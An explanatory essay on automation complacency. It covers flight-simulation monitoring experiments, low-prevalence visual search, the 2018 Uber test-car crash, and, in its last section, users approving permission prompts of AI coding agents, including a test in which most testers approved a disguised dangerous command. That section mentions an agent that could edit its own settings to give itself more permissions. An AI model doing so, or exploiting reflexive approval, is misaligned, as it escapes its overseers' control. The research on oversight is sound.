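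This matches the distinction between resilient and vulnerable near misses, because the events that looked harmless produced no measurable learning. It is also evidence that organizations do not ignore all near misses. Madsen says in The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016) that airlines pay more attention to near misses than any other industry, but that those "considered benign might be slipping through the cracks."

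Airlines cannot investigate every error as if it had nearly killed someone. Madsen told Newswise that 68 percent of commercial flights involve at least one potentially hazardous error, and very few of those errors lead to an accident. Concentrating on events that look serious makes sense if appearance is a good guide to risk, but not when appearance depends on luck, as it did when foam struck a booster instead of the orbiter in October 2002. The airline study is observational, and because accidents are so rare, small safety gains after minor near misses would be hard to detect.

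In a study of anomalies on NASA's unmanned missions from 1989 to 2010, Madsen and his colleagues found that people recognized more near misses when leaders stressed the importance of the project and put safety ahead of goals such as efficiency. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* quotes Madsen as saying that people "over-weigh what happened instead of what could have happened", but that effective leadership can change this. The finding concerns recognition, which is only the first step. NASA kept flying the shuttle for years after it had recognized the O-ring erosion and the foam strikes.

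## Experiments on people who monitor reliable automation

An overseer who knows exactly how risky a system is can still miss a failure by looking elsewhere when it happens. Psychologists have studied this in the laboratory since about 1990. They give volunteers a simulated cockpit, let software do part of the work, and count how many of its failures the volunteers catch.

### The flight simulation of 1993

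Many later researchers have built on the experiments in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). Forty people worked through four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), an earlier report on 24 adults, describes the set-up in detail.

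Each participant used a joystick to keep a target centred and pumped fuel between tanks to hold the levels steady. Meanwhile, software monitored four gauges for temperature and pressure. A pointer moved away from the middle of its gauge sixteen times every ten minutes, at unpredictable moments. The software usually detected the fault, lit a red warning and corrected it within four seconds. When the software missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to see the displaced pointer and press a key before the fault cleared by itself.

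The software's reliability was the share of these faults that it caught. In one condition, reliability stayed constant at 87.5 percent (14 of 16 faults) for half the participants and 56.25 percent (9 of 16) for the other half. In the other condition, it alternated between those two levels every ten minutes. All participants knew that the software could miss faults and that they had to catch any it missed.

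The two conditions did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes. From then on, people with alternating reliability caught more of the software's failures, and after 40 minutes they were catching over 80 percent. People with constant reliability continued to catch few. For the last 20 minutes of the final session, the experimenters switched the software off to imitate a catastrophic failure. People in the constant condition then improved, but still did worse than the others.

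When people had only the gauges to watch, they detected failures very well, however reliable the automation was. The failures were therefore easy enough to see, and people missed them only when they had two other tasks to do at the same time.

Complacency in these experiments seems to have depended more on how consistent the automation was than on how good it was. People whose software missed seven faults in every 16 did about as badly as people whose software missed two. Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted that consistency would matter. They drew on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a fixed view of a device when they first meet it, and stop questioning that view if the device keeps behaving the same way. If this explanation is right, a consistently mediocre machine discourages checking as much as a consistently good one.

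The early report had only 24 adults in four groups, so it could easily have missed a real difference between the two constant levels of reliability. Singh, Tiwari and Singh tested 120 non-pilots at three levels of reliability and did find more complacency when reliability was high and constant.

An inattentive overseer does less harm if the software seldom fails, so the overseer's detection rate alone isn't enough to tell which arrangement is safer. The alternating software caught 71.9 percent of faults on average. If its overseer caught 80 percent of the rest, the two together would miss 5.6 percent of all faults. Software that steadily caught 87.5 percent of faults would need an overseer who noticed at least 55 percent of its failures to match that. Parasuraman and colleagues found that person and software together caught more faults when reliability alternated, though the software's average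 reliability across all participants was the same in both conditions.

Missing a failure also made the software seem more reliable than it was. A correct key press immediately returned the pointer to the centre, but a missed fault simply disappeared. Someone who noticed one of the two failures in a ten-minute block of the 87.5 percent condition would have known of 15 faults, 14 of which the software had caught, and could have concluded that it was 93 percent reliable.

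### Longer and cleaner records

Aircraft systems fail far less often than twice every ten minutes. For *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman made the conditions more realistic by having the automation fail only once in a session, either early or late. Many of the participants who also had manual tasks missed the failure, and more people missed a late failure than an early one.

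That result fits the idea that people become less vigilant after automation runs without error, although the run was very short. If faults had come as often as in the 1993 simulation, a person would have seen the software correct 32 faults in 20 minutes. After 32 successes and no failures, the chance that the software misses the next fault could still be as high as about 9 percent. Anyone who stopped checking because of those 20 minutes trusted the software far more than its record justified.

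The late misses may have another cause. Norman Mackworth's studies of watch-keeping in the 1940s showed that people get worse at detecting rare signals within the first half hour, even with no automation to trust. In a single session, researchers cannot separate that decline from the effect of growing confidence in the machine.

In two studies, Bailey and Scerbo (2007, *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*) had participants fly a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring displays for failures. They also tested whether participants would detect a single automation failure over three sessions. Realistic levels of reliability severely impaired monitoring, which also got worse as participants gained experience with the system. Because the decline built up with experience, tiredness within a single session can't easily explain it.

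Monitoring was worst on the displays that demanded the most thought. The 1992 report includes suggestive evidence of a similar pattern from a separate experiment. Software took over one of the three flight tasks at a time and occasionally made small errors. Participants noted half of these errors in tracking, which was simple to follow, but only a quarter in fuel management, which was complex.

Bailey and Scerbo also found that as reliability rose, trust rose and monitoring declined. Bailey had reported in an earlier dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity* (2004), that people who expressed more trust and confidence in automation, and who used it more, were worse monitors overall. This is the closest laboratory match to the claim that a good record lowers vigilance by raising trust. But a more reliable system also fails less often, and people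 may miss rare failures for reasons unrelated to trust.

### Rare targets without any automation

Airport screeners and radiologists search images for things that are rarely there. Psychologists call the share of images that contain a target its prevalence. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, showed that low prevalence makes people very inaccurate. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that the miss rate in the 2005 study's artificial baggage search rose fourfold when prevalence fell from 50 percent to 1 percent.

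The Boston radio station WBUR (2011) reported an example that Jeremy Wolfe gave in a talk, based on his laboratory results. When 20 bags with weapons are mixed into a stack of 40, a typical searcher misses about four of them, but misses eight or nine when the same 20 bags are in a stack of 1,000. The miss rate rises from about 20 percent to over 40 percent, even though the weapons are no harder to see.

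A searcher who spends less effort on each bag in the second stack may be acting reasonably. In the first stack, one bag in ten holds a weapon that the searcher will miss, compared with fewer than one in 100 in the second. Looking carefully at a random bag is therefore worth much less in the second stack, although at an airport the possible harm would still justify it.

The effect gets stronger as targets become rarer. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) used data from a game in which players searched luggage for 78 kinds of illegal item, and found that detection fell roughly in line with the logarithm of an item's frequency. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92 percent of items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. Stephen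 Mitroff, one of the researchers, thinks players adjusted their search to the frequency of each item. Players had also had less practice at recognizing the rarest items, which is a separate problem from not looking for them.

Some misses are motor errors. After a long run of empty images, people get used to pressing the "nothing there" key and press it too soon. Observers can often catch these mistakes if they can correct their last answer. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared 60 people searching for targets at 10 or 50 percent prevalence and instead attribute most misses at low prevalence to attention drifting away from the task.

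Professional experience does not remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in trained radiologists and in Transportation Security Administration officers, who screen passengers at US airports. The paper also calls the effect stubborn because many attempts to reduce it have failed.

The rarity of failures cannot explain why people missed them in the 1993 flight simulation, because people who had seven to find in every ten minutes did no better than people who had two. At the much higher reliability that Bailey and Scerbo studied, though, rarity and trust would both make people more likely to miss a failure, so some misses that seem to come from trust in the machine may come from the ordinary difficulty of finding something rare. An overseer who did not trust a system at all could still miss its one failure in 10,000 actions, just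 as a baggage screener can miss a knife because few bags contain one. The comparison has limits, since a screener must answer yes or no for every bag, while someone watching a cockpit display can go for minutes without making any decision about it.

### Where the attention goes

Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed two decades of these findings in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They argue that complacency and automation bias overlap, because in both a person pays too little attention to the information that would reveal the machine's mistake. A complacent person doesn't look at the gauges, while a person with automation bias may accept a recommendation without looking at the data behind it, or look at the data and fail to take them in.

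In Parasuraman and Manzey's account, complacency can reinforce itself. Someone with several tasks has to divide attention between them, and the automated task seems to need the least. How much attention it loses depends on the person's attitude to automation, the workload and the system's past reliability. If nothing bad follows, the person has been rewarded for not checking and is likely to check less next time. They compare this to "learned carelessness". A visible failure makes the person monitor the automation more closely, at least for a while.

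Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice doesn't overcome it. They reached similar conclusions about automation bias, which also affected teams and which instructions did not prevent. Some of the evidence on experts comes from experiments by Ulla Metzger and Parasuraman with professional air traffic controllers, who used an aid that warned of conflicts between aircraft. When the aid missed a conflict, controllers were less likely to detect it than when they worked without the aid. Eye-tracking showed that controllers who missed the conflict looked at the radar display less often than those who caught it.

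In a study summarized in a 2021 review from the research organization MITRE, 40 undergraduates monitored an automated system while tracking a target and managing fuel by hand, in two 40-minute sessions a day apart. Those who scored high on a questionnaire about complacent attitudes to automation did worse at both monitoring and tracking. At least among these students, then, the poor monitors had not simply shifted their attention to tracking, which should have improved their performance on that task. Questionnaire scores correlated at 0.60 with proneness to boredom and at 0.71 with everyday lapses of attention and memory.

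Some of the overseers' attention may have gone to daydreaming. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* found that mind wandering affected how engaged people were in the task but did not depend on how reliable the automation was, so a good record doesn't seem to encourage it. Time on the task does seem to matter. *Brain mechanisms of automated conflict avoidance simulator supervision* recorded brain activity in people supervising an automated system and found that the signals associated with monitoring weakened the longer they worked. Parasuraman and Manzey's account could still be right, because people who trust a gauge can neglect it without daydreaming. But these results suggest that bored overseers differ from trusting ones, and that only the trusting ones are responding to the automation's track record.

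### Lost skill and the cost of taking over

Noticing a failure is of little use if the overseer can't then do the job. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made this argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a still widely cited paper about operators of industrial plants. Designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. The operator must also watch the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong.

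Bainbridge explains why automation makes it harder for operators to take over. Physical skills fade without use. An operator who used to make smooth, well-timed adjustments by hand may, after years of watching, overcorrect and make the process oscillate. Knowledge fades too, because people recall most easily what they use often and learn how a process behaves mainly by controlling it and seeing the results. Yet operators have to take over when something is already wrong, which requires more skill than running the process normally. She warned that the first generation of automated plants relied on skills their operators had acquired under manual control, and that the next generation of operators would not have those skills.

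Mackworth's results implied that even a motivated person can't stay attentive for much more than half an hour to a display on which very little happens. If a computer makes decisions faster than a person can, or by methods a person would not use, the operator can't verify each decision and can judge only whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

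Bainbridge argued from existing research, and her claims about skill concern months and years, which laboratory experiments rarely cover. Short periods of automation seem to do little damage. In the 1992 experiment in which software took over one task at a time, participants worked by hand for ten minutes, had one task automated for ten and then took it back, and repeated this four times. Parasuraman and colleagues found no lasting loss of performance when participants returned to manual control, but the experiment was too short to test Bainbridge's claims.

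Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments in a meta-analysis, *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014). They ranked systems by degree of automation, meaning how much of the work the machine does in gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. People using more highly automated systems performed better and had less work to do while the system functioned, but when it failed, they performed worse and understood the situation less well. Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, after the idea that a taller tree falls harder.

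The losses were most likely when automation recommended or chose actions rather than only analysing information. People who have to choose an action themselves must look at the situation, so they may notice an error by the machine, but they can skip looking if the machine chooses for them. The meta-analysis does not imply that designers should never automate recommendations or choices, since the gains in normal running may outweigh rare losses.

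### Aids that start well and get worse

In most of these experiments, the automation's reliability stayed constant. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which an aid could become less reliable without warning. Sixty people used an automated aid to inspect smartphone screens for scratches. In each of 12 scenarios, the aid was either 75 or 90 percent reliable for at least the first 60 trials. For the next 100 trials, its reliability was either the same or 5 or 10 percentage points lower. Participants checked the aid's individual judgements and pressed a button if they thought its reliability had declined.

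Tan and colleagues estimated how far an aid's performance had to drop before a participant had an even chance of reporting a decline. By the end of the 100 trials, the required drop was 4.59 points for an aid that had started at 90 percent and 2.52 points for one that had started at 75 percent. People were therefore more lenient toward the better aid, although no clear difference appeared in the first 60 trials.

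This looks like complacency, but the full pattern is more favourable to the participants. The coefficients that Tan and colleagues published for their model give the chance that a typical participant had reported a decline by trial 100:

| Actual drop in reliability | Aid started at 75% | Aid started at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 9% |
| 5 points | 68% | 55% |
| 10 points | 91% | 94% |

With the weaker aid, people reported a decline in its accuracy in nearly a third of the cases where there was none. With the better aid, they made far fewer false reports, missed more of the small declines and caught the large ones just as often. They were also better overall at telling a real decline from none, as one would expect, because the same drop in accuracy causes a larger proportional increase in errors when the aid is better. A five-point drop raises the errors of a 90 percent accurate aid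 by half, from about 10 in 100 trials to 15, but raises those of a 75 percent accurate aid by only a fifth, from 25 to 30.

According to Tan and colleagues, participants whose aid performed well at first adopted a more conservative standard for reporting a decline. Whether that standard was too conservative depends on how much worse it is to miss a small decline than to raise a false alarm, and the experiment set no penalties for either error. People would probably do worse outside the laboratory, because these participants knew that the aid might deteriorate, had a button for reporting it and examined its output one item at a time.

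*AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026), an article on government use of AI, describes a more worrying result from the psychologist Nicolas Spatola's own experiments. He says that people came to rely more over time on AI systems that gave direct answers than on systems designed to support their thinking. When the system later gave wrong guidance, those who had come to rely on it were less able to detect even obvious errors. Spatola describes the experiments only briefly, in support of a policy argument, so they are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. They fit the meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, in which losses were most likely once the machine supplied the decision.

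### Whether a missed failure is an error

In *Attention and Complacency* (2000), Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that a missed failure proves complacency only if the person was checking less often than was optimal. Experiments such as the 1993 simulation counted missed failures but didn't measure how often people looked at the automation. Moray later suggested the word "eutactic" for someone who checks at the optimal rate.

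The 1993 simulation supports this objection. Each fault stayed visible for ten seconds, so a participant who glanced at all four gauges every ten seconds could catch every fault, while one who glanced every 30 seconds would catch about a third. Sixty glances in ten minutes is a lot of effort to find the two faults that the more reliable software missed. The experimenters had also told participants to focus on tracking and fuel because software would be handling the gauges, so someone who looked every 30 seconds and missed most of the faults may have been following instructions.

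But people in the alternating condition had the same instructions and caught over 80 percent of the failures, and their tracking and fuel management were not significantly worse. The others could apparently have watched the gauges more closely without doing much worse on the manual tasks. The people whose software steadily missed seven faults in 16 are the hardest to defend as optimal, because they had the most failures to find, and so the most to gain from looking, yet their detection rate was no better than that of people with more reliable software. With groups this small, a real decline in performance on the manual tasks could have gone unnoticed, so the comparison weakens Moray and Inagaki's objection but does not refute it.

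Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued in *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004) that "complacency" is a folk model, an everyday label that researchers mistake for an explanation. The label is used to explain why an operator missed a failure, but the evidence that the operator was complacent is the missed failure itself. No observation could prove such an explanation wrong, and it identifies no mental process that an experimenter could examine separately.

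In *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation* (2008), Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied that these constructs are measurable, distinct from the performance they help predict, and falsifiable. Several of the experiments support this argument. Bailey asked people about their trust and separately counted the failures they missed, so the two measures could have turned out to be unrelated. Metzger and Parasuraman recorded where controllers looked. In 1992 Parasuraman and colleagues predicted that the constant and alternating groups would perform equally at first and then diverge, and a different result would have counted against their prediction.

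Dekker and Hollnagel's objection is harder to answer when "complacency" appears in an accident report, because investigators seldom have a record of where the operator was looking.

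## The 2018 Uber test-car crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, the ride-hailing company's self-driving car division, had installed its own driving software in the car, a Volvo XC90. It employed an operator to sit in the driver's seat, watch the road and take over in an emergency. A camera inside the car recorded where the operator was looking. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates serious transport accidents, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), compares the operator's glances with the software's log.

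### The last six seconds

Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The software was driving the car, which was approaching at about 44 mph.

| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects her by radar and classes her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "other" and "vehicle" | Looking down |
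| 2.6 | Classes her as a bicycle, then predicts that she will stay in the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classes her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Registers an emergency and holds off braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding off | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
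| 0.02 | Disengages | Takes the steering wheel |

The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit her. The operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

The software detected Herzberg early enough but never correctly predicted her path. It predicted an object's path partly from the object's earlier positions, but it discarded those positions whenever it reclassified the object. It kept reclassifying Herzberg, so it repeatedly treated her as a newly detected object. It could predict that someone would cross the road outside a crosswalk only if it had consistently classified them as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

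According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, when Herzberg was 243 feet ahead and entering the next lane. Full braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped the car in time. Video from the car shows her only in the last two seconds, but investigators who visited at the same hour could see much further than the video suggests. In a police test, an officer could see a colleague in dark clothes from 637 feet away. The officer was driving at 5 mph and knew someone would be there, so the distance is a generous estimate.

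The operator had about one second to take control before the crash, and the alarm sounded only a fifth of a second before impact. Nineteen minutes earlier, when the system sounded an alert that it was disengaging, she had taken three seconds to take control.

### The operator's glances and her 73 earlier trips

The car had been moving on public roads for 31.5 minutes, and the operator had spent 34 percent of that time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road where the crash happened one loop later. She looked down 23 times in roughly the last three minutes, including seven times for at least three seconds. Streaming-service records show that her account was playing a television show for the whole trip. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's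 data show that she had not.

Nobody has calculated the optimal rate of checking for this job, but no plausible rate would let an operator go 26 seconds without looking at the road while testing a prototype on a city street. Her glances are therefore closer to the proof that critics of the word "complacency" demand than a missed signal alone would be.

It is harder to show that past success caused the inattention. The operator had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, cited those trips in a separate statement to explain why she watched her phone. His explanation is plausible, but the investigation did not compare her glances on this trip with those on her first ones, so nobody can tell whether they grew longer with experience. She also knew that Uber banned phone use at the wheel, so streaming a show was a deliberate violation,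 and the earlier trips may only have made it feel safe.

Seventy-three loops without a crash were too few to show that the car was safe. By the rule of three, they are consistent with a crash on up to 4 percent of loops. Uber's whole fleet had driven the 11.2-mile route about 50,000 times, or 560,000 miles. Even if the software had driven all those miles without a death, the upper bound would be one fatal crash in about 187,000 miles, more than 500 times the rate of one per 100 million miles that developers use as a benchmark. The record also depended on the operators, who took over when the software got something wrong, so it could not show how safe the car would be with nobody watching.

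### What Uber had changed

When the operator began her training in 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road, and the other sat in the passenger seat and noted unusual events on a laptop. That autumn, about five months before the crash, Uber gave both jobs to one person. Fortune (2019) reported that other developers, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two. Uber said that a new tablet had made note-taking simple enough for one person, and that the change let it run more cars. The remaining operator had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and had no colleague beside her to notice if she used a phone.

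Landsberg, an NTSB board member, thought Uber had dropped the second person partly because "everything was going so well". If he is right, the company relaxed for the same reason an individual might. But the rest of the NTSB report mentions only the tablet and the wish for more cars as reasons, so his interpretation is the only evidence that the good record influenced the decision.

Uber had also set the Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Volvo's system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. After the crash, Uber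 changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo to run both systems together.

Uber's own software braked less readily. After detecting an emergency, it waited one second because Uber feared that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the software did not alert her when the delay began. After the delay, it would brake hard only if it could prevent the collision entirely without exceeding 0.71 g, about three-quarters of the car's maximum braking on that road.

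The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of how much these limits increased the impact speed. Braking at 0.71 g from the moment the software registered the emergency would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to about 17 mph. However, Uber also limited how quickly the braking force could build up. With that limit in place, the car would still have hit Herzberg at 30 mph or more, so removing the one-second delay alone would have achieved little.

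These choices made the operator the main protection against a known weakness. Uber trained its operators to expect pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, and operators told investigators they had encountered such pedestrians on test drives. Yet managers seldom watched the recordings that would have shown whether operators were watching the road. Uber said it checked recordings at random but could not document how often, and the checks usually followed a report of a possible violation. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash.

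Even these infrequent checks caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber's rules called for dismissing anyone who used a phone while operating a car, but it dismissed only nine of the 18 and retrained the others. It also applied its drug-testing policy only occasionally. Uber's tolerance of departures from its own rules resembles normalization of deviance, but there is no sign of the repeated reviews through which NASA came to accept O-ring damage and foam strikes. Uber had no safety division or formal safety plan, and many of its checks had been weak from the start. It relaxed its precautions most clearly when it removed the second operator.

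The fleet's history gave managers little reason to worry. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber recorded 37 crashes and incidents while the software was driving. Another vehicle hit the test car in 33 of them, and no test car hit a pedestrian.

### Drivers who watched the road and still crashed

The claim that an attentive operator would probably have prevented the Tempe crash assumes that a person who sees a hazard will act. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues tested this assumption in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) with 106 Volvo employees who did not work on automated driving. Each supervised an XC90 as it followed another car around a test track for about 30 minutes at up to 43 mph. The car in front then swerved to reveal an inflatable car or a filled garbage bag about three seconds ahead.

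In the first experiment, 30 drivers received brief instructions to supervise, and the car braked for the obstacle by itself. Eleven of them looked away or closed their eyes for more than eight seconds, one for 39.6 seconds. Another was asleep when the obstacle appeared. The Tempe operator's longest glance was within the range that these ordinary people reached in half an hour, though the researchers had forbidden phones and the drivers had nothing to watch. However, they were on an empty test track and had less reason to look up than she did.

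The other 76 drivers had to avoid the obstacle themselves. Their car reminded them to look at the road when they looked away, and 60 of them had watched training videos that explained what it could not detect. Between 10 and 15 seconds before the obstacle, they were looking at the road 93 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent in the first experiment. Yet 21 of the 76, or 28 percent, crashed. Adding reminders to hold the steering wheel did not help. Nine of 30 drivers crashed with them and seven of 30 without, a difference that could easily be chance.

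Many of the drivers who crashed said they had trusted the car to brake or had realized too late that it would not. Half an hour of smooth driving could not justify that trust, because the car had kept its lane and its distance from the car in front but had not yet met an obstacle. For 16 of the drivers, the car had even drifted out of its lane halfway through the drive. Six of them did nothing about the drift, and five of the 16 later hit the bag.

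Victor and colleagues concluded that drivers must watch the road and also understand that they need to act. Their results support this, but in the third experiment drivers who looked away still crashed more often. Six of the 16 drivers who crashed glanced away during the last five seconds, compared with three of the 44 who did not crash. Drivers who crashed also reported much higher trust, but they gave those ratings afterwards, when they may have been trying to explain what they had done.

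The track was also artificial, and some drivers suspected that hitting the target would be harmless. No group drove by hand, so the experiment cannot show how many would have crashed without automation. A simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, compared manual driving with Level 2 automation, in which the car steers and controls its speed while the driver must keep watching. With the automation, drivers responded to hazards significantly later, and with less time to spare, than when they drove themselves.

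An attentive operator in Tempe would have faced the same uncertainty about whether the car would act. Uber expected operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent, not merely because the software had misclassified something. She would have had about two seconds to see Herzberg, conclude that the car would not brake, and brake hard herself. Most of the Volvo drivers did something similar, and Uber's operators had at least three weeks of training. The NTSB's "likely" is reasonable, but the experiment suggests that a substantial minority of attentive people would have waited too long.

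### Who was to blame

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It called her long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". The contributing causes included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency, all of which the NTSB attributed to a poor safety culture. They also included Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

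The Board does not decide legal fault. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber as a company. The following year prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

The argument for holding her responsible is that she was trained, rested and aware of the phone ban, and had a clear view of the road. Boredom may explain why her mind would wander, but it did not force her to play a television show. The experiments do not show that the job is impossible, since 72 percent of the Volvo drivers who had to avoid the obstacle did so.

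The operator's defenders can cite the NTSB's own summary of the research, which says people are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures. Laboratory detection rates support that view. Avoiding an obstacle 72 percent of the time is also far from enough when the obstacle may be a pedestrian, and Uber asked its operators to stay alert for much longer than half an hour, allowing up to four and a half hours of driving before a compulsory break.

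The operator could have done much better than she did, but Uber should also have expected that some operators would do no better, especially after it caught 18 of them using phones. A conviction may deter others from watching television at the wheel, but the threat of one would not have helped the Volvo drivers, who were already looking at the road and waiting for the car to brake.

### Newer cars and repeated use

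Ordinary drivers now supervise similar systems without Uber's training. Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, report that about 28 percent of vehicles newly registered worldwide in 2024 had partial automation. They also cite four-week road trials in which drivers became more likely over time to be distracted or take their hands off the wheel. Those trials used systems from 2017, which monitored drivers less closely than newer ones.

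The researchers ran two studies in which 45 people made five 25-minute drives through a simulated city, a day or two apart. The car let them take their hands off the wheel but tracked their eyes and warned them if they looked away too long. In one study, the car handled every ordinary situation. In the other, it sometimes reached a limit and gave the driver four seconds' notice to take over. Both studies also included a failure without warning.

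Nkusi and colleagues call the number of critical responses to these failures "alarming", given that the car was monitoring the drivers. Drivers who had experienced the announced limits kept their trust closer to what the car could do, watched the road more consistently and intervened better. This agrees with the laboratory finding that people monitor unreliable automation more closely when its performance varies. However, the researchers asked participants to imagine driving home after a tiring day and to make themselves comfortable, with a tablet of videos and quizzes within reach. The temptation was realistic, but this setup probably caused more distraction than simply telling participants to supervise the car would have.

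The car in these studies followed UN Regulation No. 171, a standard for approving new driver-assistance systems, and warned drivers who looked away for more than five seconds. The Tempe operator's last look away from the road lasted about five seconds. Under that rule alone, a warning would have come about one second before impact at the earliest, so warnings could have saved Herzberg only if earlier ones had broken the operator's habit of looking away.

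## Users who approve the actions of AI coding agents

A coding agent is a program, built around a language model, that carries out programming tasks on a user's computer. The user asks for a change, such as fixing a bug, and the agent reads the project's files, edits them, runs commands, looks at the results and decides what to do next. The user has much the same job as Uber's operators had, except that a coding agent, unlike a moving car, can wait for an answer. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, reports that the agent's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

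### How permission prompts work

Before the agent writes a file or runs a command, it shows the proposed action in a permission prompt and waits for the user to answer yes or no. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system of this kind for scientific computing. The agent can edit files in the user's project freely. It must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home directory, because it could otherwise change its own settings and give itself more permissions. It must also ask before submitting a computing job.

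Users can usually reduce the number of prompts by writing an allow-rule, which lets a certain kind of command run without a prompt, or by switching on a bypass mode, which turns all prompts off. Some allow-rules are broader than they look. A rule that lets the agent run any Python script lets it do almost anything the user could do, including deleting files or sending them to a stranger.

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried out five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. Users often had to choose between frequent prompts and an automated reviewer they could barely inspect or control. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode prompted users to approve every action its permission settings covered, and Michael and Roesner found no way to approve these actions in advance. They cite earlier research in which people overwhelmed by prompts granted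 more permissions than they should have.

### What a 97 percent approval rate can show

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of permission prompts but reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents before starting a larger task. A quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written an allow-rule for shell commands, and Anthropic considers most of these rules about as permissive as allowing every command.

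Anthropic takes the 97 percent as a sign that many users click through by reflex. But a careful user would also approve nearly everything if nearly every request were safe. Let h be the share of prompts that are harmful, d the user's detection rate, and f the share of harmless prompts that the user rejects for other reasons, such as preferring a different command. The approval rate is then

(1 − h)(1 − f) + h(1 − d)

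If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful and users reject 3 percent of the harmless ones, a user who catches every harmful command will approve 96.9 percent of prompts, and a user who catches none will approve 97.0 percent. The approval rate therefore gives almost no information about whether people would notice a dangerous request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93 percent of prompts and that the company's automated reviewer was even more permissive with ordinary work, blocking only 0.4 percent of harmless actions in a test on the company's own traffic.

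The contrast with plans is more informative because it shows that users do object to some requests, but the two aren't directly comparable. People can reject a workable plan because they would prefer another approach, while a request to run a test gives them little to disagree with. They may also concentrate on the plan because they expect the agent to follow it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) summarizes a 2026 study by Shipi Dhanorkar and colleagues, which found that experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. Relying on the plan is an efficient way to supervise an agent that follows it, but if the agent departs from the plan, the user has to notice at the approval prompt.

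### The test with a dangerous command

To measure the detection rate directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers, who knew only that they were in a coding study, used Claude Code in a purpose-built environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt's text was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving the prompt did not run the dangerous command, because only the displayed text had changed.

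Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused the command. The detection rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89 percent.

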